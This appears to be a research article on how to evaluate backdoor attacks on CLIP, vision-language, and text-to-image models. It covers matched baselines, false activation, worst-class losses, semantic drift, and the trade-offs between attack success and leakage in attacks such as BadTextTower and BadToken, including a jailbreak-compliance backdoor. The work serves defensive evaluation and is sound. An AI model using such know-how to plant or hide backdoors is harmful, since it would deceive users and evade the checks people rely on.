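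The right baseline also depends on what the attacker trained. BadVision, another attack in the benchmark, changes only the vision encoder and uses its own training procedure. Because it skips the caption training, the fairer comparison is with the original model. BadVision's caption score of 105.4 is 0.7 points below that model's score. It is 20 points below the scores of the other backdoored models, but those had the caption training.

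BadToken modifies the training objective, and its measured drop in accuracy depends on which model it is compared with. The model with its refusal backdoor scored 65.6 on VQA, 11.1 points below the original model. But BadToken also uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. An ordinary LoRA run with the same trigger scored 72.4. So 4.3 points of the drop occur without BadToken's objective, and the remaining 6.8 are a better estimate of the drop caused by that objective.

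Someone deciding whether to download a model may reasonably care about its total change from the original, whatever the cause. But measuring how much the backdoor itself degrades the model requires the matched reference.

### Ten familiar classes

For BadTextTower, Xiang and colleagues report that the backdoored CLIP model has a clean accuracy of 0.9797 on CIFAR-10. Here too, the high accuracy doesn't show that the attack did no harm, because they also trained the model on CIFAR-10. One part of the training objective rewards correct classification of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it has the same weight as the part that creates the backdoor.

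The backdoor's effect on clean accuracy should be measured against a model given the same training on CIFAR-10 without the terms that create and confine the backdoor. OpenAI's original model of this size, without fine-tuning, classifies roughly 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, depending on the wording of the class texts, so a comparison with it would make the backdoor seem to improve accuracy by about eight points. BadTextTower's high accuracy isn't unusual, since the other backdoored CLIP models for which Xiang and colleagues report clean accuracy score between 0.971 and 0.979. If the matched model scored 0.985, the backdoor would have lowered accuracy by half a point, and if it scored 0.980, by almost nothing. Such differences should be measurable, since clean accuracy varied by only about 0.0002 across three training runs of BadTextTower.

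Even with a perfect reference, CIFAR-10 accuracy would leave most of the model untested. BadTextTower changes only the text encoder, so any gain in accuracy must come from moving the embeddings of the ten class texts. But the encoder accepts any sentence, and people use it to search for things like wedding dresses or two dogs beside a red car. The classification term and the term that keeps ordinary text embeddings near their original positions both use only the ten class texts, so neither covers such searches. The model could become much worse at telling a tractor from a combine harvester without losing any accuracy on CIFAR-10.

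The retrieval tests on COCO don't fill this gap, because they track only the airplane pictures. Recall on ordinary COCO captions or accuracy on a dataset with hundreds of classes would be a better test. Both would need comparisons with the original model as well as the matched reference, since fine-tuning on ten classes can itself damage a model's other abilities.

A clean accuracy of 0.9797 is also compatible with a good deal of false activation, since it means 203 mistakes in 10,000 images. If all 203 were airplanes that the model matched to the plain automobile text, the backdoor would activate on 20% of airplanes even without a trigger in the text. That is unlikely, but ruling it out requires counting those matches separately.

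### When the output appears without the trigger

The weakest image triggers in *BackdoorVLM* show why a success rate needs this count beside it. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the backdoor should make the model say "banana" instead of "car" when someone asks about a picture of a car. These are the shares of answers with the substituted word:

| Model | Trigger | Poisoned data | Without trigger | With trigger |
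|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Noise patch | 1% | 11.2% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Wave pattern | 1% | 10.1% | 25.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Blended picture | 1% | 0.0% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Noise patch | 1% | 7.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Wave pattern | 1% | 8.4% | 23.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Noise patch | 5% | 0.1% | 71.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Wave pattern | 5% | 1.1% | 68.3% |

In the top row, the patch raises the share of bananas by only 5.9 percentage points. About two thirds of the 17.1% "success" would probably have occurred without the patch. The original model never made the substitution, so the poisoned training caused the error, but the trigger had little control over it.

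As with some of the two-part triggers, a likely reason is that the model could hardly detect the patch, so it learned to say "banana" some of the time whether the patch was there or not. At 5% poisoning it learned to detect the patch, and the false activations almost disappeared. More poisoned data made this backdoor stronger and more selective, so a weak backdoor may still produce many false activations.

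The ordinary scores do not reflect these false activations. The model that output "banana" in 11.2% of untriggered answers about cars scored 126.0 on CIDEr and 75.2 on VQA, the same as models with no false activations. Questions about cars are presumably too small a part of those tests to affect the average.

The choice of reference matters here too. In the benchmark's jailbreak task, the attacker's output is compliance with a harmful request, which the original LLaVA-1.5 already gives 35.6% of the time. With the noise patch as the trigger, the backdoored model complied with 26.1% of requests without the patch and 32.3% with it. The attack therefore left the model less likely to comply than the original, even with the trigger present. This is probably because the training data included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Part of the improvement may also come from the scoring,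 which looks for set opening phrases that only the fine-tuned models had been trained to produce.

Poisoning with the same trigger made Qwen2.5-VL less safe on untriggered requests, whereas it had made the other model safer. Without the patch, the backdoored Qwen2.5-VL complied with 15.4% of the requests, compared with 7.5% for the original model.

A clean model can also produce the attacker's output when the trigger is present. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, the simplest trigger is a small natural picture in the corner of a larger one, and the attacker wants the model to describe only the small picture. A clean model does this 43.33% of the time, because the small picture is plainly visible. The backdoored model does it 92.00% of the time on one set of photographs and 88.33% on another, so the backdoor accounts for only about half of the backdoored model's success. With disguised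 triggers that show no recognisable object, the clean model produces the target description at most 2% of the time, so nearly all of the success is due to the backdoor.

A full comparison needs four rates. Write $r_b$ for the rate at which the backdoored model produces the attacker's output and $r_c$ for the same rate in the clean reference. The effect of the trigger that is due to the backdoor is

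$$\bigl[r_b(\text{trigger})-r_b(\text{no trigger})\bigr]-\bigl[r_c(\text{trigger})-r_c(\text{no trigger})\bigr]$$

Attack success rate is only the first term, $r_b(\text{trigger})$. It is a good approximation when the other three terms are near zero, as they are if the trigger is a meaningless word and the target is unusual. It becomes inaccurate if the model can't detect the trigger, the trigger itself suggests the target, or clean models often produce the attacker's output.

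### Images, sound and text

Most tests of ordinary performance cover images and text. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also tests sound. The attack targets the connector, the small module that passes an encoder's output to the language model. In systems such as PandaGPT, images, audio and text share one connector. The researchers implant the backdoor using one example and 49 altered copies of it, all in one modality. Specially altered inputs in the other modalities can then also activate it.

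The study built a poisoned PandaGPT connector for each of the three modalities and tested it on unmodified inputs. The table gives three caption scores and the change in each from the clean connector. Like CIDEr, these scores measure overlap with human captions. Leakage in this study means false activation, the share of unmodified inputs that produce the sentence "This is a backdoor".

| Modality poisoned and tested | Images | Audio | Text |
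|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.0700 (0.00) | 0.0086 (0.00) | 0.0258 (+0.01) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.2571 (0.00) | 0.1717 (+0.02) | 0.2430 (+0.07) |
| METEOR | 0.2124 (0.00) | 0.1862 (0.00) | 0.2705 (+0.01) |
| Leakage | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These results are encouraging for the attacker, since no score falls visibly and the target sentence never appears. But rounding could hide a large relative change in the audio column. A reported change of 0.00 could be as large as 0.005 in either direction, and the BLEU-4 score is only 0.0086. The clean connector could have scored 0.0136, in which case poisoning lowered the score by more than a third.

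The 0.07 gain in the text column is also large, at about 40% of the clean connector's ROUGE-L score. The poisoned connectors were trained on 450 ordinary captioned examples, so this may be the same training effect as in *BackdoorVLM*. Comparing them with a connector trained on only those 450 examples would show whether the backdoor itself lowered the score.

The precision of the leakage figure depends on how many inputs the researchers tested, which they don't state. With no activations in 100 inputs, the true rate could be a few per cent, but with none in 3,000 it would be at most about 0.1%. The researchers also used ordinary inputs, which are unlikely to resemble the one example the connector had learned to answer with the target sentence. Other photographs of the same scene would be a harder test.

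Wang and colleagues tested each connector only on the modality they had used to poison it. The three columns therefore cover only three of nine possible combinations and don't measure, for example, how well a connector poisoned with audio handles photographs. The missing combinations may not matter much for false activation, because unaltered audio and text were further than images from the inputs that activate the backdoor. Before any alteration, the average cosine similarity to the image example used to build the backdoor was 0.54 for images, 0.23 for audio and 0.25 for text.

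Ordinary performance is a greater concern, because the training terms that protect it use clean examples only from the poisoned modality, while all modalities pass through the same weights. Poisoning with audio changed those weights by 24% in relative size and poisoning with text by 21%, compared with 6% for images. Someone who installed the audio-poisoned connector to describe photographs might notice a decline that the published scores don't show.

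### What an average hides

A test score can also stay the same while the model fails on one kind of input. Suppose a test set has 100 equally common classes, and the model's accuracy falls by 30 points in one class and stays the same in the rest. Overall accuracy falls by $30/100=0.3$ points, which most papers would describe as negligible. If another class gains 30 points, overall accuracy doesn't change.

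Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, propose measures for such losses. They study repair, in which a defender modifies a backdoored image classifier to remove the backdoor. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on clean images of class $c$, the loss in that class is

$$D_c=\max\bigl(A_c(\text{before})-A_c(\text{after}),\,0\bigr)$$

A class that improves counts as zero, so gains in one class can't cancel losses in another. The worst-class loss, $D_{\max}$, is the largest $D_c$. The tail loss is the average over the worst-affected fifth of the classes. If $D_{(1)}\ge D_{(2)}\ge\dots$ are the losses in descending order and $k$ is a fifth of the number of classes,

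$$D_{\text{tail}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}D_{(i)}$$

When $k$ isn't a whole number, the last class included gets only partial weight. For example, GTSRB has 43 traffic-sign classes, which makes $k$ 8.6, so the eight largest losses count fully and the ninth gets a weight of 0.6.

The tail loss distinguishes one damaged class from several. With 100 classes, a loss of 30 points in one class gives a tail loss of $30/20=1.5$. Losses of 30, 28, 26 and 24 points in four classes give $108/20=5.4$, although the worst-class loss is 30 points in both cases.

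Song and colleagues applied six repair methods to models with three kinds of backdoor. For each method they chose the version with the highest overall clean accuracy among those that had reduced attack success to 10% or less, and only then looked at individual classes. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

| Dataset and attack | Repair method | Change in clean accuracy | Worst-class loss | Tail loss |
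|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | Fine-tuning | −0.58 | 13.67 | 7.05 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | ANP | −1.91 | 52.00 | 12.43 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | I-BAU | −0.69 | 29.50 | 15.88 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 | +0.72 | 25.00 | 11.13 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware | I-BAU | +0.69 | 25.19 | 6.60 |

In the D3 row, the repair almost eliminated the backdoor and slightly raised clean accuracy, but one class lost 25 points. The fine-tuning row and the I-BAU row for CIFAR-100 show nearly the same change in overall accuracy, but the worst-class and tail losses are more than twice as large in the I-BAU row.

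It is hard to predict which classes repair will damage most. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the attacker's target class was never the worst affected, although ANP, which removes suspicious neurons, took 52 points from it in one case. Different repair methods also tended to damage different classes. For a typical pair of methods, only 22% of the classes badly affected by either method were badly affected by both. Checking a few classes chosen in advance would therefore miss much of the harm.

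Small values of these measures can arise by chance, because both pick out the worst results and count every decline as a loss. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair changes the results for ten images in each class, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The accuracy of a typical class will then move by about 3 points, and the largest loss among the 100 classes will usually be about 8. So the smallest worst-class loss that Song and colleagues found on CIFAR-100, 9 points, could be mostly chance, but losses of 25 or 52 points could not. Comparing two clean models that differ only in their random starting point would show how large a loss to expect from chance alone.

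The same measures could assess the attack itself, with the matched clean reference as "before" and the backdoored model as "after". The source and target classes, and classes that resemble them, would deserve particular attention. For a model that answers in free text, an evaluator can group the questions by subject instead of by class. In *BackdoorVLM*, a separate score for questions about cars would have revealed the mistaken references to bananas.

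Some benchmarks already divide their scores. MME has separate totals for perception and for cognition, which covers tasks such as arithmetic and translation. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* uses MME to compare a clean LLaVA-1.6 with two poisoned versions. Perception rose from 1,336 to 1,360 and 1,363, while cognition fell from 316 to 305 and 308. These changes may be due to chance, but a combined total would have risen for both poisoned versions and hidden the fall in cognition.

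## Changes in meaning that accuracy does not show

Even a separate score for each class or subject only counts right and wrong answers. A backdoor can also change how a model represents an ordinary sentence or picture without changing any answer in a test. Semantic drift measures this change directly. For an input $x$ without a trigger, it is one minus the cosine between the embedding from the clean reference and the embedding from the backdoored model:

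$$D(x)=1-\cos\bigl(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\bigr)$$

Drift is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A small value can mean a sizeable turn, because drift grows roughly with the square of the angle. A turn of 10 degrees gives a drift of 0.015, 20 degrees gives 0.06 and 40 degrees gives 0.23.

### Drift and decisions

Accuracy depends on which class text is closest to an image, while drift depends on how far each text has moved. Suppose an image lies at 0 degrees in a flat space, with two class texts at the angles below:

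| Texts before | Texts after | Drift | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 60° | 50° and 80° | 0.06 for both | The first text, before and after |
| 30° and 31° | 32° and 31° | 0.0006 for the first, 0 for the second | Changes from the first to the second |

In the top row, both texts have moved far, but the decision is the same. Still, the winning text's cosine has fallen from 0.87 to 0.64, which would matter to a search engine that hides results below a fixed score. In the bottom row, a drift one hundredth as large changes the decision.

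CLIP is often closer to the bottom row. In tests on CIFAR-100, *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) found an average cosine of only 0.26 between images and their correct class texts, an angle of about 75 degrees. The correct text's median lead over the best wrong one was 0.005. At that angle, turning the correct text 0.3 degrees directly away from an image would erase a lead of 0.005, with a drift of only about 0.00001. Margins can also be small in applied tasks. When *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) used CLIP to judge how engaged students looked, all the similarities between video frames and the four class texts were within about 0.07 of each other.

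Drift limits how much a text's cosine with an image can change, but the actual change depends on the direction in which the text embedding turns. A text with drift $D$ can change its cosine with any image by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, which is 0.35 for a drift of 0.06. Few turns go directly away from a given image, and a turn of that size in a random direction, in a space of 512 dimensions, would typically change the cosine by only about 0.015.

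Drift can be harmless. If training applied the same rotation to all image and text embeddings, every drift value could be large without any score changing. Evaluators should therefore report drift alongside a measure of how the model's behavior changed.

### Similarity on clean captions

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022), an early paper on attacking text-to-image models, includes a measure of this kind. The attack puts backdoors into the CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts. The usual trigger is a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin letter. To check ordinary behaviour, Struppek et al. took 10,000 COCO captions without the trigger, compared the clean and backdoored encoders' embeddings of each caption, and averaged the cosine similarities. One minus that average is the mean semantic drift.

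They also measured image quality and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a test set with 1,000 classes. Their measure of quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The table shows averages over five target prompts for several weights on the part of the training objective that creates the backdoor:

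| Text encoder | Similarity on clean captions | FID | ImageNet-V2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.82% |
| Same training, backdoor weight zero | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.11% |
| Standard backdoor | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.24% |
| 50 times the standard weight | 0.90 | 16.39 | 65.77% |
| 100 times the standard weight | 0.40 | 140.91 | 8.75% |

The standard backdoor seems to have done little harm, with a mean drift of 0.02, or about 11 degrees. Even that figure seems to overstate the backdoor's effect. In the zero-weight row, which is a matched clean reference, training without the backdoor produced a drift of about 0.01 and slightly *lower* accuracy, so fine-tuning alone could explain the loss of accuracy and perhaps half of the drift.

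At 50 times the standard weight, FID was better than in the original model, although the captions had drifted by 0.10 and accuracy had fallen by four points. FID does not compare images with their prompts, so a model could score well while producing realistic images of the wrong things.

Severe damage does show up in general averages. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested IBA, another attack on the CLIP text encoder, on clean prompts and found an FID of 48.70 and an image–text similarity of only 15.8 out of 100. Damage that affects only a few kinds of prompt is harder to detect.

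### Prompts close to the target

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, argue that averages over ordinary captions miss the harm because few of those captions concern the attacker's target. They reproduced a variant of the attack by Struppek and colleagues in which a trigger such as "6" is meant to make the picture black-and-white. The backdoor made the model worse at producing black-and-white pictures on request. Without the trigger, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" produced a colour picture.

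To measure this, Chen and Zhu made 120 prompts related to the target by combining 20 subjects, such as a woman, a bridge and a robot, with six phrases for the style, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". They made 120 control prompts by combining subjects with neutral phrases such as "studio photo". The mean drift of the related prompts was 9.43 times that of the controls. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that blurs pictures and 1.50 for one with a dog as its target.

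A ratio doesn't show how far the prompts moved. Drifts of 0.0943 and 0.01 give a ratio of 9.43, and so do drifts a tenth as large. But the full distributions show that the black-and-white prompts shifted as a group, more than the controls but less than prompts with the trigger. They also show that some of the black-and-white prompts moved much further than others.

Chen and Zhu then checked whether the drift affected the pictures. They generated each picture with both models from the same random seed and used an unmodified CLIP to score how well it matched its prompt. With $s$ for that score and $I$ for the picture, the change is

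$$\Delta s(x)=s(x,I_{\text{bd}})-s(x,I_{\text{clean}})$$

For black-and-white prompts, the similarity fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third, while the change for the controls stayed near zero. Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups, gave $t=-3.61$ and $p<0.001$.

They contrast the fall of 0.10 with a drop from about 0.30 to 0.28, which they attribute to earlier work by Struppek and colleagues. This exaggerates the difference, because 0.10 is the far end of a distribution and 0.02 is a change in an average. The earlier score also measures something else, because Struppek and colleagues obtained their clean value of 0.30 by comparing a clean model's pictures with the attacker's target prompts, not by testing ordinary prompts. They used that value as a reference for judging whether the backdoor worked.

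The t-test is better evidence. If each group had 120 prompts with one picture each, a $t$ of −3.61 means the two averages differ by about half a standard deviation. That is a real decline, but most black-and-white prompts can't have lost close to a third of their score unless the scores varied widely. The p-value is probably somewhat too small, because the 120 prompts combine the same 20 subjects with the same six phrases, so they aren't independent.

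### A local deformation

Chen and Zhu explain the damage as a deformation of the embedding space around the target. Training pulls the embeddings of sentences with the trigger towards the target's, while another part of the objective holds those of ordinary sentences in place. In their account, the target's embedding hardly moves, but those of nearby sentences shift to accommodate the sentences with the trigger.

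Write $\Delta f(x)=f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ for the displacement of a prompt. For a prompt $x$ close to the target $x_0$, they use a linear approximation:

$$\Delta f(x)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J\,(x-x_0)$$

The Jacobian $J$ describes how quickly the displacement changes as one moves away from $x_0$. If the target barely moves, the first term is small and the second accounts for most of a neighbour's movement. Prompts consist of words, so the difference $x-x_0$ idealises a small change in wording.

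They tested this account with two measurements. Both start from an anchor prompt $x_0$ and $M$ close variants $x_i$, which for the style backdoors keep the subject and replace the style phrase. The first measures local sensitivity:

$$g(x_0)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f_{\text{clean}}(x_i)-f_{\text{clean}}(x_0)\rVert}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two prompts are 0.5 apart in the clean encoder and their displacements differ by 0.1, that pair contributes 0.2. If the whole neighbourhood moves as a block, $g$ is zero, however far it moves.

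The second measurement tests whether the differences share a few directions. It collects the vectors $\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)$ as the rows of a matrix and calculates the matrix's singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$, which measure how much the rows vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The share that belongs to the top two is

$$\mathrm{EVR@2}=\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

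A value near 1 means that almost all of the differences lie in one plane.

Both values were generally higher around black-and-white prompts than around controls. Neighbouring prompts had moved by different amounts, mostly along a few shared directions. Chen and Zhu think styles are fragile because many prompts share the directions that represent a style, so a change along one direction affects all those prompts.

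The choice of phrases may explain part of this result. Two of the six black-and-white phrases differ only in their hyphens, and two others both contain "grayscale". The neutral phrases are more varied, ranging from "portrait photo" to "high quality photo". Near-identical phrases make the denominator of $g$ small, and they may vary in fewer directions even without a backdoor. One could check this by measuring the same prompts in a harmlessly fine-tuned encoder. Chen and Zhu fine-tuned such an encoder for their picture scores but evaluated it on general prompts.

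Chen and Zhu found a similar pattern in an image encoder backdoored with an attack called Noisy Alignment. The target was a lorikeet, and photographs of other birds drifted slightly more than photographs of lorikeets, as expected if the target stays nearly still. Unrelated images drifted less. But encoders from different training runs can have differently oriented embedding spaces, so Chen and Zhu first rotated one space to match the other as closely as possible on unrelated images. If they used the same images as controls, the rotation itself would have helped keep the controls' drift low.

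### Where the damage is small

The dog backdoor had no significant effect on how well pictures matched their prompts ($t=0.21$, $p=0.83$). The positive sign means that prompts about dogs did slightly *better* than the controls on average. Chen and Zhu nevertheless describe "severe, targeted failures" among the worst cases, based on these changes in similarity:

| Position in the distribution | Dog prompts | Controls |
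|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% begins at | −0.0185 | −0.0126 |
| Worst 5% begins at | −0.0261 | −0.0229 |
| Worst 1% begins at | −0.0415 | −0.0423 |

The gap is 0.006 in the top row and 0.003 in the middle row, and in the bottom row the controls did worse. With 120 prompts in a group, the worst 5% is six prompts and the worst 1% is about one, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The evidence for harm near the target is therefore good for the black-and-white backdoor but weak for the dog backdoor.

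Drift also depends on the method of attack. Chen and Zhu tested a backdoor based on Textual Inversion, which trains only the embedding of one placeholder token. Black-and-white prompts and controls then had almost the same scores as in the clean model, apart from a few outliers. A prompt without the placeholder passes through the same weights as before, so it should not drift at all. The outliers may therefore reflect noise in generating or scoring the pictures, and measurements of that noise would be a useful baseline for the other experiments.

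If a backdoor has shifted the prompts around its target, disabling the trigger won't necessarily move them back. Chen and Zhu discuss a defence that edits the trigger's representation to act like an empty prompt. This can stop the attack, but a prompt without the trigger still passes through an encoder that is distorted in much the same way. They argue this but don't measure drift before and after such a repair. Instead of editing the trigger, they suggest aligning the encoder with a clean reference on a varied set of prompts.

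### Related concepts in Nightshade

*Nightshade* (2023) shows in more detail how damage fades with distance. The attack poisons training data so that a text-to-image model produces the wrong thing for an ordinary concept, such as a cat for "dog". It has no separate trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, but its tests cover many concepts that the attacker did not target.

The table gives how often pictures from SD-XL, a version of Stable Diffusion, failed to show the requested concept, according to a CLIP classifier. Distance is the straight-line distance from the poisoned concept in the model's text embedding space.

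| Distance from poisoned concept | Concepts (average) | 100 poisoned samples | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Unpoisoned models fail on up to 8% of pictures in similar tests, so the bottom row shows no clear damage. With 200 poisoned samples, the average failure rate over all 2,000 concepts is 6.6%, which would look normal even though the model fails more than a third of the time on about 70 concepts. More poisoning widened the damaged area, but mostly within a distance of 9.

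Distance from the poisoned phrase in the embedding space didn't predict all of the damage. The model poisoned on "fantasy art" also produced corrupted pictures for "a painting by Michael Whelan", a fantasy artist, although the prompt contained neither that phrase nor anything close to it in the embedding space. Pictures in Van Gogh's style were unaffected.

*Nightshade* also helps interpret the 0.10 fall that Chen and Zhu found. In its tests, a clean SD-XL scored 0.33 for image–text similarity, and a model that produced random noise scored 0.20. A fall from 0.30 to 0.20 would therefore leave a picture matching its prompt about as well as noise does, though scores from different set-ups aren't strictly comparable.

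### BadTextTower's 20 degrees

Xiang and colleagues report a mean prompt drift of 0.0627 for BadTextTower but do not define the term. They probably computed it as one minus the cosine, because part of their training objective uses that formula to limit movement of the clean class texts. The drift would then correspond to an angle of about 20 degrees. If the figure were instead the straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1, the angle would be only 3.6 degrees and one minus the cosine would be 0.002.

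A text that has turned by 20 degrees has moved about half as far as the usual gap between unrelated class texts in CLIP. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (Goodge, Hooi and Ng, 2024) compared the ten CIFAR-10 class texts with about 1,850 texts for ImageNet labels, most of them unrelated, and found an average cosine of around 0.75, or 41 degrees. The angle is this small because CLIP places texts close together whatever they mean. The comparison is approximate because the paper used a slightly different version of CLIP.

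A movement of 20 degrees is large for texts whose meaning should stay the same, and the clean accuracy of 0.98 does not show it. Some of the movement may have been useful. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* shows that when ordinary training adapts CLIP's prompts to a classification task, the class texts move away from each other and towards images of their own classes. Training on CIFAR-10 may have moved BadTextTower's texts in the same way. A comparison with a matched clean reference would show how much of the 20 degrees the backdoor caused.

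If the mean covers the ten class texts, it could also have come from all ten turning by about 20 degrees, or from one turning by 68 degrees while the other nine stayed still. The separate values for automobile and airplane would be the most useful to know.

Xiang and colleagues kept the visual encoder frozen during training and report a maximum absolute drift of $2.38\times10^{-7}$ for it. This appears to be the largest difference in any single embedding value rather than one minus a cosine. It equals $2^{-22}$, the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point values between 2 and 4. It is rounding error, so the image embeddings are effectively unchanged, and any semantic drift in BadTextTower is in the text embeddings.

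### Choosing the test prompts

All of these results depend on which prompts the evaluator tests. Random captions will mostly miss a small damaged area, while prompts chosen only from that area will make the model seem worse than it is. A good test needs three groups, all without the trigger. For BadTextTower they might look like this:

| Group | Examples | What high drift could mean |
|---|---|---|
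| Near the target | "a jet on a runway", "a glider over hills" | The backdoor has distorted the area around "airplane" |
| Near the source | "a taxi in the rain", "a red pickup truck" | The plain source text has moved along with the triggered one |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of soup", "two dogs on a beach" | Training has changed the encoder as a whole |

Chen and Zhu tested both prompts near the target and unrelated prompts. The style backdoors they studied have no source class, but BadTextTower has one. Its triggered text differs from the plain automobile text only by "xbtd", so training that shifts one could easily shift the other too. Ordinary searches for cars might then return aircraft or get worse in other ways.

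Evaluators can choose related prompts by their distance in the clean encoder, as in *Nightshade*, and report the results in bands of distance. Distances in the backdoored encoder are less suitable because the backdoor may have changed them. Evaluators also need prompts that people consider related. *CRCE* (2025), a study of how to remove concepts from text-to-image models, warns that CLIP's distances don't always match human judgements of meaning, and the Michael Whelan example shows that an attack can damage related prompts that a distance measure misses. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* combines both approaches in its test of incomplete triggers. It sorts reworded prompts into nine types, with 100 prompts in each, and compares each type's similarity to the full trigger with how often it activates the backdoor.

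The wording should be about equally varied in all three groups, so that near-duplicates in one group don't distort the comparison. The groups also need to be large if the worst cases matter. An evaluator needs 1,000 prompts in a group to have 50 in its worst 5%.

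## Trade-offs between attack success, leakage and clean utility

Training a backdoor to do better on one of these measures can make it worse on another. BadTextTower's training objective shows where the conflicts lie, because it adds up three kinds of error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}}$$

Training minimizes the total, with the constants $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_s$ weighting the clean and specificity terms. The alignment term is small when airplane photographs match the automobile text with "xbtd" in front. The clean term is small when the plain class texts still classify pictures correctly and stay near their original embeddings. The specificity term is small when the triggered text scores low on everything except airplanes and adding "xbtd" to the other class texts barely changes their embeddings.

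Alignment conflicts with clean behaviour because training that moves the triggered automobile text towards airplanes tends to move the plain text too, which the clean term penalises. Alignment conflicts with specificity on pictures that share features with airplanes, such as birds against a blue sky. The specificity and clean terms conflict on automobiles because the specificity term pushes the triggered text away from automobile photographs, while the clean term keeps the plain text close to them.

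Those two terms also complement each other. The specificity term compares the cat text with and without "xbtd" inside the new model, so it would stay small even if both versions moved together to the wrong position. The clean term prevents this by keeping the plain cat text close to its original position.

A lower specificity penalty doesn't always mean less leakage. The penalty depends on how high the triggered text scores, but that text only causes leakage if it scores highest. On a photograph of a frog, training will keep lowering the triggered text's score even if the frog text already scores much higher.

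### Four versions of one attack

Xiang and colleagues trained four versions of BadTextTower that differ in which part of CLIP could change. In the table, QHR measures attack success and OTL-ex-source measures leakage. The counts again assume 8,000 test images outside the source and target classes.

| Part trained | QHR | OTL-ex-source | Leaked images | 95% interval for leakage | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
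| Text encoder | 0.991 | 0.0024 | 19 | 0.0014–0.0037 | 0.9797 |
| Projection and embedding | 0.983 | 0.0014 | 11 | 0.0007–0.0025 | 0.9775 |
| Both encoders | 0.996 | 0.0040 | 32 | 0.0027–0.0056 | 0.9747 |
| Visual-only control | 0.991 | 0.0116 | 93 | 0.0094–0.0142 | 0.9770 |

In the first three rows, attack success and leakage rise together. Training the whole text encoder instead of only its projection and embedding weights captures eight more airplanes and eight more unintended images. Training both encoders captures a further five airplanes but also 13 more unintended images. Clean accuracy is highest when the whole text encoder alone is trained. None of the three versions is best on every measure, so an attacker would have to choose between them.

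The control, which changes only the image encoder, has the same QHR as the text-encoder version but nearly five times the leakage and slightly lower clean accuracy, so there is no trade-off between the two. A text trigger can work with an unchanged text encoder because an ordinary CLIP model already gives the text a slightly different embedding when "xbtd" is in front, and training can move the embeddings of airplane photographs towards it. Those of other photographs may move the same way, which would explain the extra leakage.

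### Chance and missing experiments

Counts this small vary a lot by chance. The interval for the text encoder overlaps with those for the projection version and for both encoders, so the table doesn't establish that it ranks between them. The intervals for the projection version and for both encoders don't quite overlap, which is fair evidence of a difference, and the control is clearly worse than all three. Reliably distinguishing leakage rates of 0.0014 and 0.0024 would take about 30,000 images per model if each model had its own test set.

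Testing the models on the same images allows a more sensitive comparison, because only the images on which they disagree matter. If all 11 images that leaked in the projection version also leaked in the text-encoder version, the models would disagree on eight images, all of which leaked only in the text-encoder version. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two sets had no image in common, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 19 would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The published rates fit either case, so this comparison requires results for each image.

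These intervals also leave out differences between training runs. Xiang and colleagues trained the text-encoder version with three random seeds, but they give repeated figures only for its QHR (0.9903, with a standard deviation of 0.0012) and clean accuracy (0.9799, with 0.0002), not for leakage or the other three versions. Based on these runs, the 95% prediction interval for the QHR of another run is about 0.984 to 0.996. The 0.996 for both encoders could therefore be ordinary variation, while the 0.983 for the projection version falls just outside the interval. The differences in clean accuracy are larger than the variation between runs.

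A single training run can give a misleading picture of attack success. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) tested methods for training a clean classifier on poisoned data. Against one attack, the V&B method left an average attack success rate of 13.85% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 28.85. Those figures are consistent with four runs near 1% and one near 65%. If so, someone who trained the model once would probably have concluded that the defence worked.

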